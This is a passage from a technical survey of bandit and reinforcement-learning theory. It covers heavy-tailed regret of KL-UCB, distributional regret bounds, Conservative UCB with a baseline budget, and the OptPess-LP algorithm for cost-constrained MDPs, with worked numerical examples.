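In nearly all of the very bad runs, the best arm happens to give low rewards in its first few plays, and the learner then rarely plays it again.

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and KL-UCB, one of the algorithms that reach the Lai–Robbins bound, tries the arm with mean 0.9 $m$ times and gets a reward of 0 each time. Without the extra $\ln\ln t$ term, the arm's index at play $t$ is $1 - t^{-1/m}$, which reaches 0.8, the mean of the next-best arm, at $t = 5^m$. After seven failures, which have a one in ten million chance of happening, the learner neglects the best arm until about play 78,000. Each further failure makes the neglect five times as long and a tenth as likely, so a neglect of length $x$ has a probability of about $x^{-1.43}$, where 1.43 is $\ln 10/\ln 5$.

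This tail is lighter than $1/x$ because a failure is clearer evidence against a mean of 0.9 than against a mean of 0.8. For a tail of $1/x$, the best arm must be able to look so bad that its data are almost as improbable under the second-best mean as under its own. Fan and Glynn call this condition discrimination equivalence. In terms of the KL divergence $d$ between distributions in the family with given means, it requires that

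$$\inf_{z<\mu_2} \frac{d(z,\mu_1)}{d(z,\mu_2)} = 1$$

for every pair of means $\mu_1 > \mu_2$. Normal rewards with a known variance $\sigma^2$ satisfy it, since the ratio is $(z-\mu_1)^2/(z-\mu_2)^2$, which tends to 1 as $z$ falls. If the very first reward is low enough, one play can be all the bad luck that is needed. Keeping rewards between 0 and 1 does not remove the problem, because the family built from the uniform distribution on that interval also satisfies the condition. Families that give the lowest possible reward a positive probability do not.

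Even for rewards of 0 or 1, the power approaches −1 as the gap shrinks. With means of 0.51 and 0.50, each failure of the better arm has a probability of 0.49 and doubles the time the learner neglects that arm, so the power is −1.03. Sixteen failures in a row, which happen about once in 90,000 runs, keep the learner away from the better arm for about 65,000 plays. The loss is then about 650, far less than with a gap of 0.1. Fan and Glynn simulated KL-UCB with a second arm at 0.4 and a best arm at 0.475, 0.5 or 0.525, in runs of 10,000, 5,000 and 3,400 plays respectively. The measured powers approached the predicted −1.26, −1.36 and −1.46.

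Unusually high early rewards from the inferior arm are much less dangerous, because the learner keeps playing that arm and its average soon falls toward its true value. For the learner to spend a constant fraction of the run on the inferior arm, that arm would have to give about $n$ misleadingly high rewards, whereas about $\ln n$ misleadingly low rewards from the best arm are enough. Fan and Glynn proved that in runs with very large regret, the inferior arm's average is close to its true value. With more than two arms, the learner plays the third-best arm more than $x$ times only if it has bad luck on both of the better ones, so under the same condition the probability of this falls as $x^{-2}$ for KL-UCB. The two best arms therefore determine the tail of the regret, although every inferior arm adds to the average regret.

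These theorems mostly concern families with one parameter. In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Panda and Agrawal (2026) studied a version of KL-UCB whose index is computed over a much broader class of distributions. They proved that the tail of its regret is no heavier than $1/x$ for any rewards within known bounds, and for unbounded rewards with a known bound on a moment slightly above the first. When the rewards can take only a known, finite set of values, they found the exact power of $x$ at which the tail decays. For bounded rewards in general, the upper and lower bounds on the tail still differ.

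### When rewards vary more than the algorithm assumes

When the tail is this heavy, average regret is a poor guide to the spread. Fan and Glynn proved that, under discrimination equivalence, the average of the $p$th power of regret grows at least about as fast as $n^{p-1}$ for every $p$ above 1. The average of squared regret therefore grows at least roughly in proportion to $n$, while average regret grows like $\ln n$. In the invented example with an average of 12.5, the standard deviation is about 447.

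A tail of $1/x$ is also the heaviest that allows logarithmic average regret, so there is no margin for error in the algorithm's assumptions. Suppose KL-UCB assumes normal rewards with variance $\sigma^2$ and the true variance is $\sigma_0^2$. Unlucky starts are then more common than the algorithm allows for, and with two arms the tail becomes $x^{-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2}$. If the true variance is larger than assumed, the area under this tail grows like a power of $n$, and average regret grows at least about as fast as

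$$n^{\,1-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2}.$$

If the true variance is twice the assumed variance, expected regret grows as $\sqrt n$. If it is ten times the assumed variance, regret grows as $n^{0.9}$, which is almost linear. The same result holds for Thompson sampling designed for normal rewards. In Fan and Glynn's simulations, the arms had means of 0.1 and 0, the algorithm assumed a variance of 1, and the true variance ranged from 1 to 4. They measured how often the worse arm got at least 80% of the plays. At a variance of 4, the rate at which this frequency fell approached $n^{-1/4}$, as predicted. At $n$ = 10,000, $n^{-1/4}$ corresponds to one run in ten.

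Correlated rewards have a similar effect even if the algorithm uses the correct variance, because low rewards then come in streaks. When each reward keeps a fraction $\beta$ of the previous one's deviation from the mean, the regret tail is at least as heavy as $x^{-(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the power is −1/3, and average regret grows at least about as fast as $n^{2/3}$. Correlation also makes the tail heavier when rewards are 0 or 1. For arms with long-run means of 0.8 and 0.7 and independent rewards, Fan and Glynn calculate a power of −1.34. If the better arm succeeds with probability 0.875 after a success and 0.5 after a failure, its mean is still 0.8, but the power becomes −0.58.

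### More exploration, lighter tails

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to divide the divergence in KL-UCB's index by $1+b$, for some positive $b$. The learner then needs $1+b$ times as much evidence before it gives up on an arm. An unlucky start must be more extreme to make it give up on the best arm, so the tail of the regret distribution falls at least as fast as $x^{-(1+b)}$. With $b = 1$, ignoring constants, the probability of a very large regret drops from one in 100,000 to one in ten billion.

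The lighter tail requires $1+b$ times as many plays of each inferior arm in the long run. Fan and Glynn proved that any algorithm must explore at least $1+b$ times as much as the Lai–Robbins bound requires if its probability of giving an inferior arm a constant fraction of the plays falls like $n^{-(1+b)}$ on every problem in a class. For normal rewards, the extra exploration also keeps average regret logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most $1+b$ times the assumed one.

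Setting $b$ to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 gave tails with powers near −1.25, −1.5 and −1.75, respectively, in simulations with normal rewards, a gap of 0.1 and 7,000 plays. The remedy also worked for correlated rewards that the proofs do not cover. In runs of 10,000 plays with $\beta$ up to 0.45, exploring up to 2.9 times as much brought the power slightly below the target of −1.1.

UCB1 already has a large margin of this kind. Its bonus is twice as wide as the one KL-UCB would use if it treated rewards between 0 and 1 as normal with variance 1/4, and doubling the width corresponds to $b = 3$. By Fan and Glynn's theorem, the tail of its regret distribution therefore falls at least as fast as $x^{-4}$. But its average regret is clearly worse than KL-UCB's. With means of 0.9 and 0.8, UCB1 plays the worse arm about $200\ln n$ times in the long run, compared with $22.5\ln n$ for KL-UCB.

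Extra exploration of this kind changes the exponent, but the tail is still a power law. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) shows that if an algorithm has very low regret on every fixed problem, its probability of linear regret cannot fall as fast as $e^{-n^\beta}$ for any positive $\beta$. This probability can fall much faster if the algorithm is allowed regret of order $\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. For two arms, the paper gives such an algorithm whose probability of linear regret falls exponentially in $\sqrt n$.

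### Bounds at every confidence level

A high-probability bound covers single runs, but it doesn't limit regret in the fraction $\delta$ of runs that it leaves out. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such a bound describes the regret distribution at only one point, and that the user has to choose $\delta$ in advance.

Lee and Oh (2026), in *Unified Framework of Distributional Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, proved bounds that hold for one algorithm at every $\delta$. In a bandit, they replace the usual bonus with $c/N_a$, where $c = \sigma\sqrt{n/A}$ and $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards ($\sigma = 1/2$ is enough for rewards between 0 and 1). With probability at least $1-\delta$, regret is then at most

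$$\sigma\sqrt{An}\,\Big(\ln\frac4\delta + \frac32\Big) + \sum_a \Delta_a .$$

This confirmed a conjecture of Lattimore and Szepesvári. For two arms with a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 plays, the bound gives:

| Share of runs left out | Regret in all other runs is at most |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1,315 |
| 0.1% | 2,190 |
| One in a million | 3,735 |

Averaging the bound over all values of $\delta$ gives an upper bound of about 869 on expected regret. Averaging it over the values below 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 1,540 on the average regret in the worst 5% of runs. If the bound held only at $\delta = 0.05$, that average could be 10,000.

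The new bonus works because it is too large for a few failures to cancel. In this example $c$ is about 112, so the estimated mean plus bonus of the 0.9 arm falls below 0.8 only if the arm's total reward is short of its expected value by more than 112 plus a tenth of the number of plays. That is impossible in fewer than 140 plays, whereas seven failures were enough to mislead KL-UCB. But the learner needs about 1,120 plays of the worse arm before that arm's bonus is smaller than the gap. The learner's regret is therefore about 112 even in ordinary runs and grows like $\sqrt n$, and the learner must know $n$ in advance.

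Lee and Oh also analysed bonuses that give logarithmic regret. With these bonuses, the guarantees for small $\delta$ apply only after many plays. If the failure probability allowed at play $t$ is $1/(t\ln t)$, which gives the best constant in the long run, the bound for a $\delta$ of one in a million applies only after 88,000 plays. With $1/t^2$ it applies after 1,000 plays, but the regret bound is larger.

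For episodic problems with the same transitions at every step, a similar bonus gives the best possible regret rate, $H\sqrt{SAK}$ up to logarithms, at every $\delta$. The bound grows only in proportion to $\ln(1/\delta)$, so lowering $\delta$ from 5% to one in a million makes it at most 4.6 times as large. Taking the smaller of this bonus and a Hoeffding bonus also gives a bound that grows like $\ln K$ when the gaps are large, but the guarantee then worsens as a power of $1/\delta$.

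No algorithm can make the worst runs as good as the average ones. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers the average regret in the worst fraction $q$ of outcomes, counting both the random choice of a problem and luck during learning. For any algorithm and any $q$ below 1/4, some distribution over problems makes this average at least

$$\frac{H-1}{2\sqrt6}\sqrt{AK\ln\frac{1}{4q}},$$

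provided that $K$ is large enough. With 4 actions, 20 steps and 10,000 episodes, that is about 1,390 for the worst 1% of outcomes and 2,730 for the worst one in a million.

Guarantees at such small probabilities depend heavily on their assumptions. Lee and Oh's bandit bound requires the user to know how noisy the rewards are, and its proof relies on the noise having mean zero at every play, whatever happened before. If there is a 1% chance that either assumption is wrong, the one-in-a-million row of the table does not describe the risk the user faces.

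## Conservative UCB: exploring without falling below a baseline

Heavy losses can also occur in ordinary runs, because a learner starts by trying options it knows nothing about. The people who deploy it often have an option that already works fairly well, such as a company's current web page or a hospital's standard treatment, and may not want to fall far below that level while the learner looks for something better. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) turns this preference into a constraint. Its example is a fictional company that cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. A regret bound for the whole run does not protect this company, since most of the losses could come in the first few weeks.

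### The budget

The bandit has a default arm, numbered 0, and $A$ alternatives. Long use has usually revealed the default's mean reward $\mu_0$. If $a_s$ is the arm that the learner chooses at play $s$, the constraint is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{a_s} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \qquad\text{for every } t,$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the default's reward that the learner may give up. The left side minus the right side is the learner's budget. Each play of the default adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to it, and each play of an arm with a mean below $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$ reduces it.

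The learner does not know the means of the alternatives, so Conservative UCB estimates the budget pessimistically. At each play, it does the following:

1. It finds the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as UCB1 does.
2. It adds up the lower confidence bounds of all the arms it has played, once for each play, and of the arm it is about to play. It then subtracts $(1-\alpha)\mu_0t$.
3. If the result is zero or more, it plays the arm. Otherwise it plays the default.

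Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\mu_0 = 0.5$. The constraint requires an average reward of 0.45 per play, so each play of the default adds 0.05 to the learner's surplus. An untried arm has a lower confidence bound of zero, so trying it could use up 0.45 of that surplus. The learner therefore plays the default nine times before its first exploratory play.

The learner explores on one play in ten until the lower confidence bound on some alternative's average reward rises above zero. With four alternatives, $\delta = 1/10{,}000$ and the simplest confidence intervals in the paper, an alternative with an average reward of 0.6 needs about 140 plays to reach that point. If the other three alternatives average 0.4, this takes about 3,600 plays in total. Until then, the learner explores no faster than a company that tests new pages on 10% of its visitors.

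### The price of the constraint

Wu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint at every play and has regret of order

$$\sqrt{nAL} + \frac{AL}{\alpha\mu_0}, \qquad L = 2\ln\frac{An^3}{\delta}.$$

This $L$ is for the simplest intervals. The first term is the regret of a similar algorithm without the constraint. The second is the extra regret caused by the constraint, which grows only logarithmically with $n$.

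The second term comes from bounding how often the learner plays the default. The last time it did so, its pessimistic budget was too low to play an alternative, so the alternatives must have used up nearly everything that earlier plays of the default had saved. Each alternative can use up at most order $L/\Delta_0$, where $\Delta_0$ is the default's own gap. If an alternative is clearly worse than the best arm, the learner soon stops playing it. If it is good, its lower confidence bound eventually rises above the required reward, and further plays add to the budget. Each play of the default saves $\alpha\mu_0$, so the learner plays it at most order $AL/(\alpha\mu_0\Delta_0)$ times. Each of these plays loses $\Delta_0$, so together they add regret of at most order $AL/(\alpha\mu_0)$.

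The constants are large. With a default of 0.5, alternatives of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1/n$, the instance-dependent version of the bound is about $360L$, of which $300L$ comes from the constraint. After 10,000 plays the bound is about 27,500, while a learner that never explored would lose only 1,000. The bound falls below the loss from never exploring only after about 380,000 plays.

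A simpler rule, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, plays the default until it has earned enough reward above the required minimum to cover the largest regret that an unconstrained learner might have over the whole run. If that regret is $R$, this takes $R/(\alpha\mu_0)$ plays, or $20R$ in the example. This number grows like $\sqrt n$ because $R$ does. For four alternatives and a million plays, $R$ is about 2,000 if we ignore constants and logarithms, so the rule would play the default 40,000 times before trying an alternative. Conservative UCB needs only enough surplus to cover its next exploratory play.

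No algorithm can avoid the price altogether. If a learner keeps its expected total reward above $(1-\alpha)\mu_0n$ whatever the alternatives are worth, then for some set of alternatives its expected regret is at least

$$\max\Big\{\frac{A}{(16e+8)\,\alpha\mu_0},\ \frac{\sqrt{An}}{\sqrt{16e+8}}\Big\},$$

provided that $n$ is large enough. This matches the upper bound apart from constants and the factor $L$. The reasoning behind the first term is that the learner can afford to lose only $\alpha\mu_0n$ relative to the default. If every alternative is worse than the default by $\Delta$, checking that none of them is better by $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ plays of each, at a total cost of about $A/\Delta$. When $\Delta$ is around $A/(\alpha\mu_0n)$, this uses the whole allowance. The learner may therefore miss an arm that is better by $\Delta$, and over $n$ plays it loses about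 $\Delta n = A/(\alpha\mu_0)$. With four alternatives, $\mu_0 = 0.5$ and 10,000 plays, this term is the larger of the two only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.6%.

The lower bound assumes only that the learner meets the constraint at the end of the run, so in the worst case, meeting it at every play adds little regret compared with meeting it only at the end. The difference was bigger in the simulations by Wu and colleagues, which used the five arms from the example above and about 4,000 runs for each point on the curves. In runs of 10,000 plays, Conservative UCB's regret rose as $\alpha$ approached zero. In a second test, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and runs of varying length, its regret per play eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB. It made little difference whether the algorithm was given the default's mean or had to learn it. Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm that Lattimore (2015) designed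 to favour chosen arms in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, had very low regret but broke the constraint in the early rounds, when it explored heavily.

### Large losses within the budget

Because the constraint applies to the running total, it permits any single loss that earlier gains can cover. After 9,000 plays of the default in the example, the learner could choose an arm with zero reward for the next 1,000 plays. Its total would be 4,500, exactly the required 0.45 per play. The confidence intervals would normally lead the learner to stop choosing such an arm much sooner, but the constraint doesn't require it to.

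Conservative UCB also assumes that no arm has a mean reward below zero. If an untried arm could lose 1,000 units in one play, a learner designed to allow for that loss would have to play the default about 20,000 times to build up enough reward above the required minimum before the constraint let it try the arm. With the assumption of nonnegative means, it would try the arm on its tenth play.

Like regret, the constraint has no separate term for harm. In the two-drug example, if the standard drug is the default, a doctor could still give everyone the strong drug under the constraint, even though it makes some patients worse. Even the company's actual revenue can fall below the limit through bad luck, because the constraint applies to the arms' expected rewards.

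Later work varied how often the learner must satisfy the constraint, mostly in linear bandits, where the baseline can choose a different action in each round. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) keeps the constraint on the running total. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) also considers a manager who checks the total only every few days, and proves that the constraint adds less regret as the checks become rarer. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every action to have an expected reward of at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's, so earlier gains cannot offset a later loss. In an ordinary bandit, this rule would forbid an untried arm forever, since its mean might be zero. A linear model makes exploration possible because an action with nearly the same features as the baseline must have nearly the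 same expected reward.

### When effects arrive late

In an MDP, going back to the baseline may not rebuild the budget straight away. For example, a shop that has let its stock run out will earn little in the first weeks after returning to its usual ordering rule. An action can also look safe for one step but lead to a state from which recovery is slow.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) examines several ways to state the constraint for a process that never restarts. One could require the rewards the learner has received to stay above $1-\alpha$ times what the baseline would have received. No algorithm can guarantee this at every step, because even the best policy can have bad luck, and an allowance for luck would have to grow like $\sqrt t$. Averaging over all possible runs of the algorithm would remove the luck, but the learner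 sees only one run and cannot estimate that average accurately. The paper therefore uses the expected reward of the particular sequence of policies the learner chose. Its algorithm, CUCRL2, keeps this above the limit at every step with high probability.

CUCRL2 works in phases. At the start of each phase, it computes an optimistic policy, as the earlier algorithm UCRL2 does, and then a pessimistic estimate of that policy's reward. The estimate must account for the policy's starting state and how long it will run, so CUCRL2 makes each phase at most one step longer than the last. If the policy might break the constraint, CUCRL2 follows the baseline for that phase.

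CUCRL2's regret still grows like $\sqrt T$, but the proof allows for order $\sqrt T$ steps following the baseline policy, compared with only logarithmically many default plays in a bandit. The proof also assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, which rules out permanent mistakes. Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a stock-ordering problem in which the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. In 100 runs, CUCRL2 satisfied the constraint throughout the first 15,000 steps at every $\alpha$ they tried. UCRL2 often violated the constraint, especially when $\alpha$ was small.

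Episodes make the problem much easier because each one starts afresh, so the learner can again get the baseline's full value by following it. Garcelon and colleagues adapted UCBVI by also computing a pessimistic value for each policy, which subtracts the bonuses instead of adding them. Before each episode, the learner uses these values to check whether the total for the policies so far and the new one stays above $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's total. The guarantee therefore covers whole episodes, not the steps within them.

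The constraint again adds a term to the regret bound that grows only polylogarithmically with the number of episodes, but this term can be very large. For a problem with three states, two actions, two steps, a baseline value of 1.1 and an optimal value of 1.2, setting $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ adds about 630 million to the bound over a million episodes. Following the baseline throughout would give a regret of 100,000. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) applies the constraint to each episode separately, so a good episode cannot make up for a bad one.

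### A baseline against an adversary

Wu and colleagues also considered the case where an adversary chooses the alternatives' rewards and the default always gives $\mu_0$. The learner follows an adversarial bandit algorithm whenever the budget is large enough to absorb a reward of zero. The term that the constraint adds to the regret bound then rises from order $AL/(\alpha\mu_0)$ to order $AL^2/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$. In the example, the factor multiplying $A$ and the logarithms increases from 20 to 400. They did not know whether the increase was necessary.

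A percentage allowance grows with the length of the run. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a default worth 0.5 per play, the learner may fall 50 million in total reward below the default after a billion plays. A stricter rule would never let the learner's total fall more than some constant below the default's. Lattimore proved that if a bandit algorithm's regret relative to one arm is at most $B$ on every problem, then on some problem its regret relative to another arm is at least of order $nA/B$. Constant regret relative to the default arm therefore forces worst-case regret that is linear in $n$.

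Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, give a short proof for two arms. The default always pays 1/2. The alternative pays $\varepsilon$ less on average in one world and $\varepsilon$ more in the other. In the first world, the learner can play the alternative at most $B/\varepsilon$ times on average, or its regret relative to the default would exceed $B$. Each of those plays provides at most $22\varepsilon^2$ of evidence, measured by the KL divergence, for a total of $22B\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1/(22B)$, the total is 1, which is too little to tell the worlds apart reliably. In the second world, the learner therefore still has a probability of at least 0.135 of playing the better arm no more than half the time, and its regret is at least

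$$\frac{n}{330B}.$$

The proof requires $1 \le B < \sqrt n/30$. For $B = 10$ and a billion plays, the lower bound is about 303,000. EXP3, which favours neither arm, guarantees a regret of at most about 53,000.

The conflict arises because the learner has to play the alternative to learn its reward. The conflict disappears if the learner sees every arm's reward in every round, as an investor sees the prices of shares they do not own. For that case, *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026), by the same three authors, gives an algorithm whose regret relative to any chosen baseline is of order $\log^2 n$. Its regret relative to the best arm is also near the best possible rate, both for random losses and for an adversary that reacts only mildly to earlier play.

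In a bandit, constant regret relative to the baseline is compatible with worst-case regret of order $\sqrt n$, up to logarithms, if the baseline already explores. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) assumes that the baseline chooses at random and gives every arm a probability of at least some positive $p$, so following it provides data about all the arms. But if a hospital's baseline gives an untested drug to one patient in 100, any harm to those patients is part of the baseline and does not count as regret.

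The algorithm mixes the baseline with an ordinary adversarial learner, which at first gets very little weight. When the baseline's estimated loss is clearly higher than that of some fixed arm, a new phase begins and the learner's weight doubles. By then the mixture has gained on the baseline. In suitable units, the first three phases gain at least 1, 2 and 4, and the fourth loses at most 8, so the total loss relative to the baseline is at most 1. The same bound holds for any number of phases.

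*Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) reduces the worst-case regret of this approach from order $\sqrt n/p$ to $\sqrt{n/p}$, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. With $p = 0.01$ and a million plays, the rate falls from 100,000 to 10,000. The algorithm also handles delayed rewards, as when a doctor treats many more patients before learning how the first ones fared. Because the results still to come could reverse the comparison with the baseline, the algorithm requires stronger evidence before it gives the learner more weight.

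In October 2026, *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* extended the method to choices made up of several parts, such as a route made up of roads. The baseline must sometimes use every road, but it need not ever use the best route. The algorithm, DUET, has regret of order $\log n$ relative to the baseline. Its regret relative to the best route is of order $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, against an adversary, but grows only like a power of $\log n$ if losses are random and one route is best. DUET does not need to know $n$ or which kind of environment it faces. The bound relative to the baseline holds on average over runs, so a single run can fall much further behind.

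## OptPess-LP: keeping a cost limit while learning

Unlike conservative UCB, which limits how much reward a learner may give up, a constrained MDP limits harm separately from reward. Each action has a cost between 0 and 1 as well as a reward, and the expected total cost of an episode must not exceed a limit $\tau$. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm, OptPess-LP, that stays within the limit in every episode with high probability and still has regret of order $\sqrt K$. The algorithm must be given one safe policy at the start.

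### A limit on expected cost

The expected total cost of an episode under policy $\pi$ is $V_c^\pi$, and a policy is safe if this is within the cost limit, $V_c^\pi \le \tau$. The learner looks for the safe policy with the highest expected reward. Its regret in an episode is that policy's expected reward minus the expected reward of the policy it used. An unsafe policy can have a higher expected reward than the best safe one, so regret in a single episode can be negative.

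In the two-drug example, let the cost be 1 if the patient gets worse and 0 otherwise. The strong drug then has an expected cost of 0.1 and the standard drug a cost of 0. With $\tau = 0.05$, giving everyone the strong drug exceeds the limit, while giving everyone the standard drug leaves the whole allowance unused. The best safe policy gives each patient one of the two drugs with equal probability. Its expected cost is 0.05 and its value is 1.15, halfway between the values of the two drugs.

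The limit also rules out planning backwards from the last step, because whether an action is acceptable in one state depends on how much cost the policy incurs in the others. The learner has to choose the whole policy at once, which it can do by linear programming. The program has one variable for each combination of state, action and step, giving the probability of being in that state at that step and taking that action. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these variables. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the program has 800 variables.

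### Why plain optimism breaks the limit

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) applies optimism to both rewards and costs. Before each episode, its OptCMDP algorithm computes the best policy for the most favourable constrained MDP consistent with the data, so it assumes the lowest plausible costs. It then plays that policy.

Suppose 1,000 patients have had the strong drug and 100 got worse. The 95% margin is 0.043, so the lowest plausible rate is 0.057. At that rate, the learner could give the drug to 88% of patients and stay within the limit, but the true expected cost would be 0.088. After 100,000 patients on the strong drug, the margin is 0.0043, the learner gives the drug to 52%, and the expected cost is 0.052. The excess over the limit shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt k$ after $k$ episodes, so the total excess over $K$ episodes grows like $\sqrt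 K$. Efroni and colleagues proved bounds of this order for both regret and violation, and Liu and colleagues convert these bounds to $\tilde O(H^2\sqrt{S^3AK})$.

### Safe episodes that pay for unsafe ones

There are two ways to add up violations over a run:

$$\sum_{k=1}^K \big(V_c^{\pi_k}-\tau\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^K \max\{0,\,V_c^{\pi_k}-\tau\}.$$

In the signed sum on the left, episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. If the limit is 1 and episodes have 20 steps, one episode with the maximum cost of 20 and 19 episodes with zero cost give a total violation of zero. The sum on the right gives 19 for the same episodes.

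Many practical algorithms produce this cancellation because of how they enforce the limit. They subtract the cost, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the reward. They raise $\lambda$ when the cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below. In the drug example, the strong drug gives 0.1 more reward and makes one patient in ten worse, so it is the better choice exactly when $\lambda$ is below 1. As $\lambda$ moves up and down past 1, the learner switches between giving the strong drug to everyone and to no one. The signed sum stays near zero, although the expected cost is twice the limit whenever the strong drug is in use. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that such oscillation also occurs in practice. Efroni and colleagues could bound the sum of positive parts for OptCMDP, but only the signed sum for their algorithms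 that use such a weight.

### The algorithm

OptPess-LP is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs. Let $N$ be the number of earlier visits to a state and action at a given step, and let $\beta = \sqrt{Z/N}$ with $Z = \ln(16S^2AHK/\delta)$. The learner knows a safe policy $\pi^0$ and its expected cost $c^0 < \tau$. The difference $\tau - c^0$ is the slack. Before each episode, the algorithm does the following:

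1. It adds $(1+HS)\beta$ to the average observed cost of each action, and $\alpha\beta$ to the average observed reward, where
$$\alpha = 1+HS+\frac{4H(1+HS)}{\tau-c^0}.$$
2. Using these figures and the estimated transition probabilities, it computes the expected cost of $\pi^0$. If this is at least $(\tau+c^0)/2$, halfway between the known cost and the limit, it plays $\pi^0$.
3. Otherwise, it considers all the policies with an estimated cost of at most $\tau$ and plays the one with the highest estimated reward.

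The amount added to the costs covers two kinds of error. The average cost may be off by $\beta$, and so may each of the $S$ transition probabilities. Since the cost still to come can be as high as $H$, the transition errors can add up to $HS\beta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated cost is therefore at least the true cost for every policy in every episode. Any policy that passes the test in the third step is then safe, and $\pi^0$ is safe by assumption.

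The learner can explore because there is slack between the standard drug's expected cost and the limit. Even if the strong drug made every patient worse, giving it to 5% of patients would respect the limit of 0.05. Those patients provide data, and the permitted share grows. With 100 bad outcomes among 1,000 patients, the highest plausible rate is 0.143 and the learner may give the drug to 35%. With 10,000 among 100,000, it may give the drug to 48%. If the standard drug itself had an expected cost of 0.05, the learner could not safely give anyone the strong drug until its risk was known, so it could never learn that risk.

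### What the slack costs in regret

The best safe policy may fail the cost test for a long time. If its estimated cost is $u$ above the limit, the learner can still play a mixture of that policy and $\pi^0$. The estimated cost of $\pi^0$ is at least half the slack below the limit, so giving $\pi^0$ a share of at most $2u/(\tau-c^0)$ is enough for the mixture to pass. This lowers the expected reward per episode by at most $H$ times that share. The last part of $\alpha$ raises the estimated rewards enough to cover this loss, so the estimated reward of the policy the learner picks is always at least the true reward of the best safe policy.

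Regret is then at most the amount by which the learner overestimates its own policies, plus the loss from episodes spent on $\pi^0$. As in the analysis of UCBVI, the terms $1/\sqrt N$ add up to order $H\sqrt{SAK}$ over the run. Multiplying by $\alpha$, which is of order $H^2S/(\tau-c^0)$, gives the leading term of the theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, OptPess-LP never exceeds the limit and has regret of at most

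$$\tilde O\bigg(\frac{H^3}{\tau-c^0}\sqrt{S^3AK} + \frac{H^5S^3A}{\min\{(\tau-c^0)^2,\ \tau-c^0\}}\bigg).$$

The second term covers the episodes spent on $\pi^0$, of which there are at most order $H^4S^3A/\min\{(\tau-c^0)^2,\tau-c^0\}$, up to logarithms.

With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps per episode and a slack of 0.5, the regret bound is about $1{,}012{,}000\sqrt K + 5.1\times10^{10}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. It falls below $20K$, the largest possible regret, after about 6.7 billion episodes. The best rate for unconstrained learning falls below $20K$ after 800 episodes. For slacks below 1, dividing the slack by 10 multiplies the number of episodes needed by 100.

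The safety guarantee, by contrast, holds from the first episode, but for a long time only because the learner keeps repeating $\pi^0$, which is assumed to be safe. Even if $\pi^0$ always follows the same path, its estimated cost includes an extra $20 \times 201 \times \sqrt{Z/N}$, which must fall below 0.25 before the learner can try another policy. In a run of 100 billion episodes with $\delta = 0.05$, this takes about 10 billion repetitions of $\pi^0$.

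### When no safe policy is known

A second algorithm by Liu and colleagues, OptPess-PrimalDual, needs to know that a policy with expected cost $c^0$ exists, but not which policy it is. It penalizes costs through a Lagrange multiplier, estimates them optimistically, and aims for a limit of $\tau-\varepsilon_k$ in episode $k$, where $\varepsilon_k$ shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt k$. The lowered limit reduces the total cost by order $\sqrt K$, which offsets the increase caused by optimism. The total violation is therefore at most a constant that does not depend on $K$, and the leading term of regret stays the same.

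That constant is about 50 billion in the running example, ignoring logarithmic factors. It would allow the learner to exceed the limit by nearly the maximum in each of the first 2.6 billion episodes. The theorem also bounds only the signed sum. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) proves a nearly constant bound on the sum of positive parts, but its regret bound grows like $K^{5/6}$. After a billion episodes, $K^{5/6}$ is a thousand times as large as $\sqrt K$.

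### Smaller bounds and the limits of improvement

With a known safe policy, *DOPE* (2021) reduced the leading term by a factor of $\sqrt S$. Its algorithm adds bonuses to the rewards and also picks the most favourable plausible transition probabilities, so that pessimism about costs slows exploration less. DOPE+, by Yu and colleagues, removed another factor of $\sqrt H$ by using the law of total variance to add less to the costs.

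Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, gave a better analysis of a 2025 algorithm called S-OPS, which also works when an adversary chooses the rewards. S-OPS picks a promising policy that may be unsafe and computes an upper bound $w$ on its expected cost. If $w$ exceeds $\tau$, it tosses a biased coin before the episode and plays the known safe policy instead with probability

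$$\frac{w-\tau}{w-c^0}.$$

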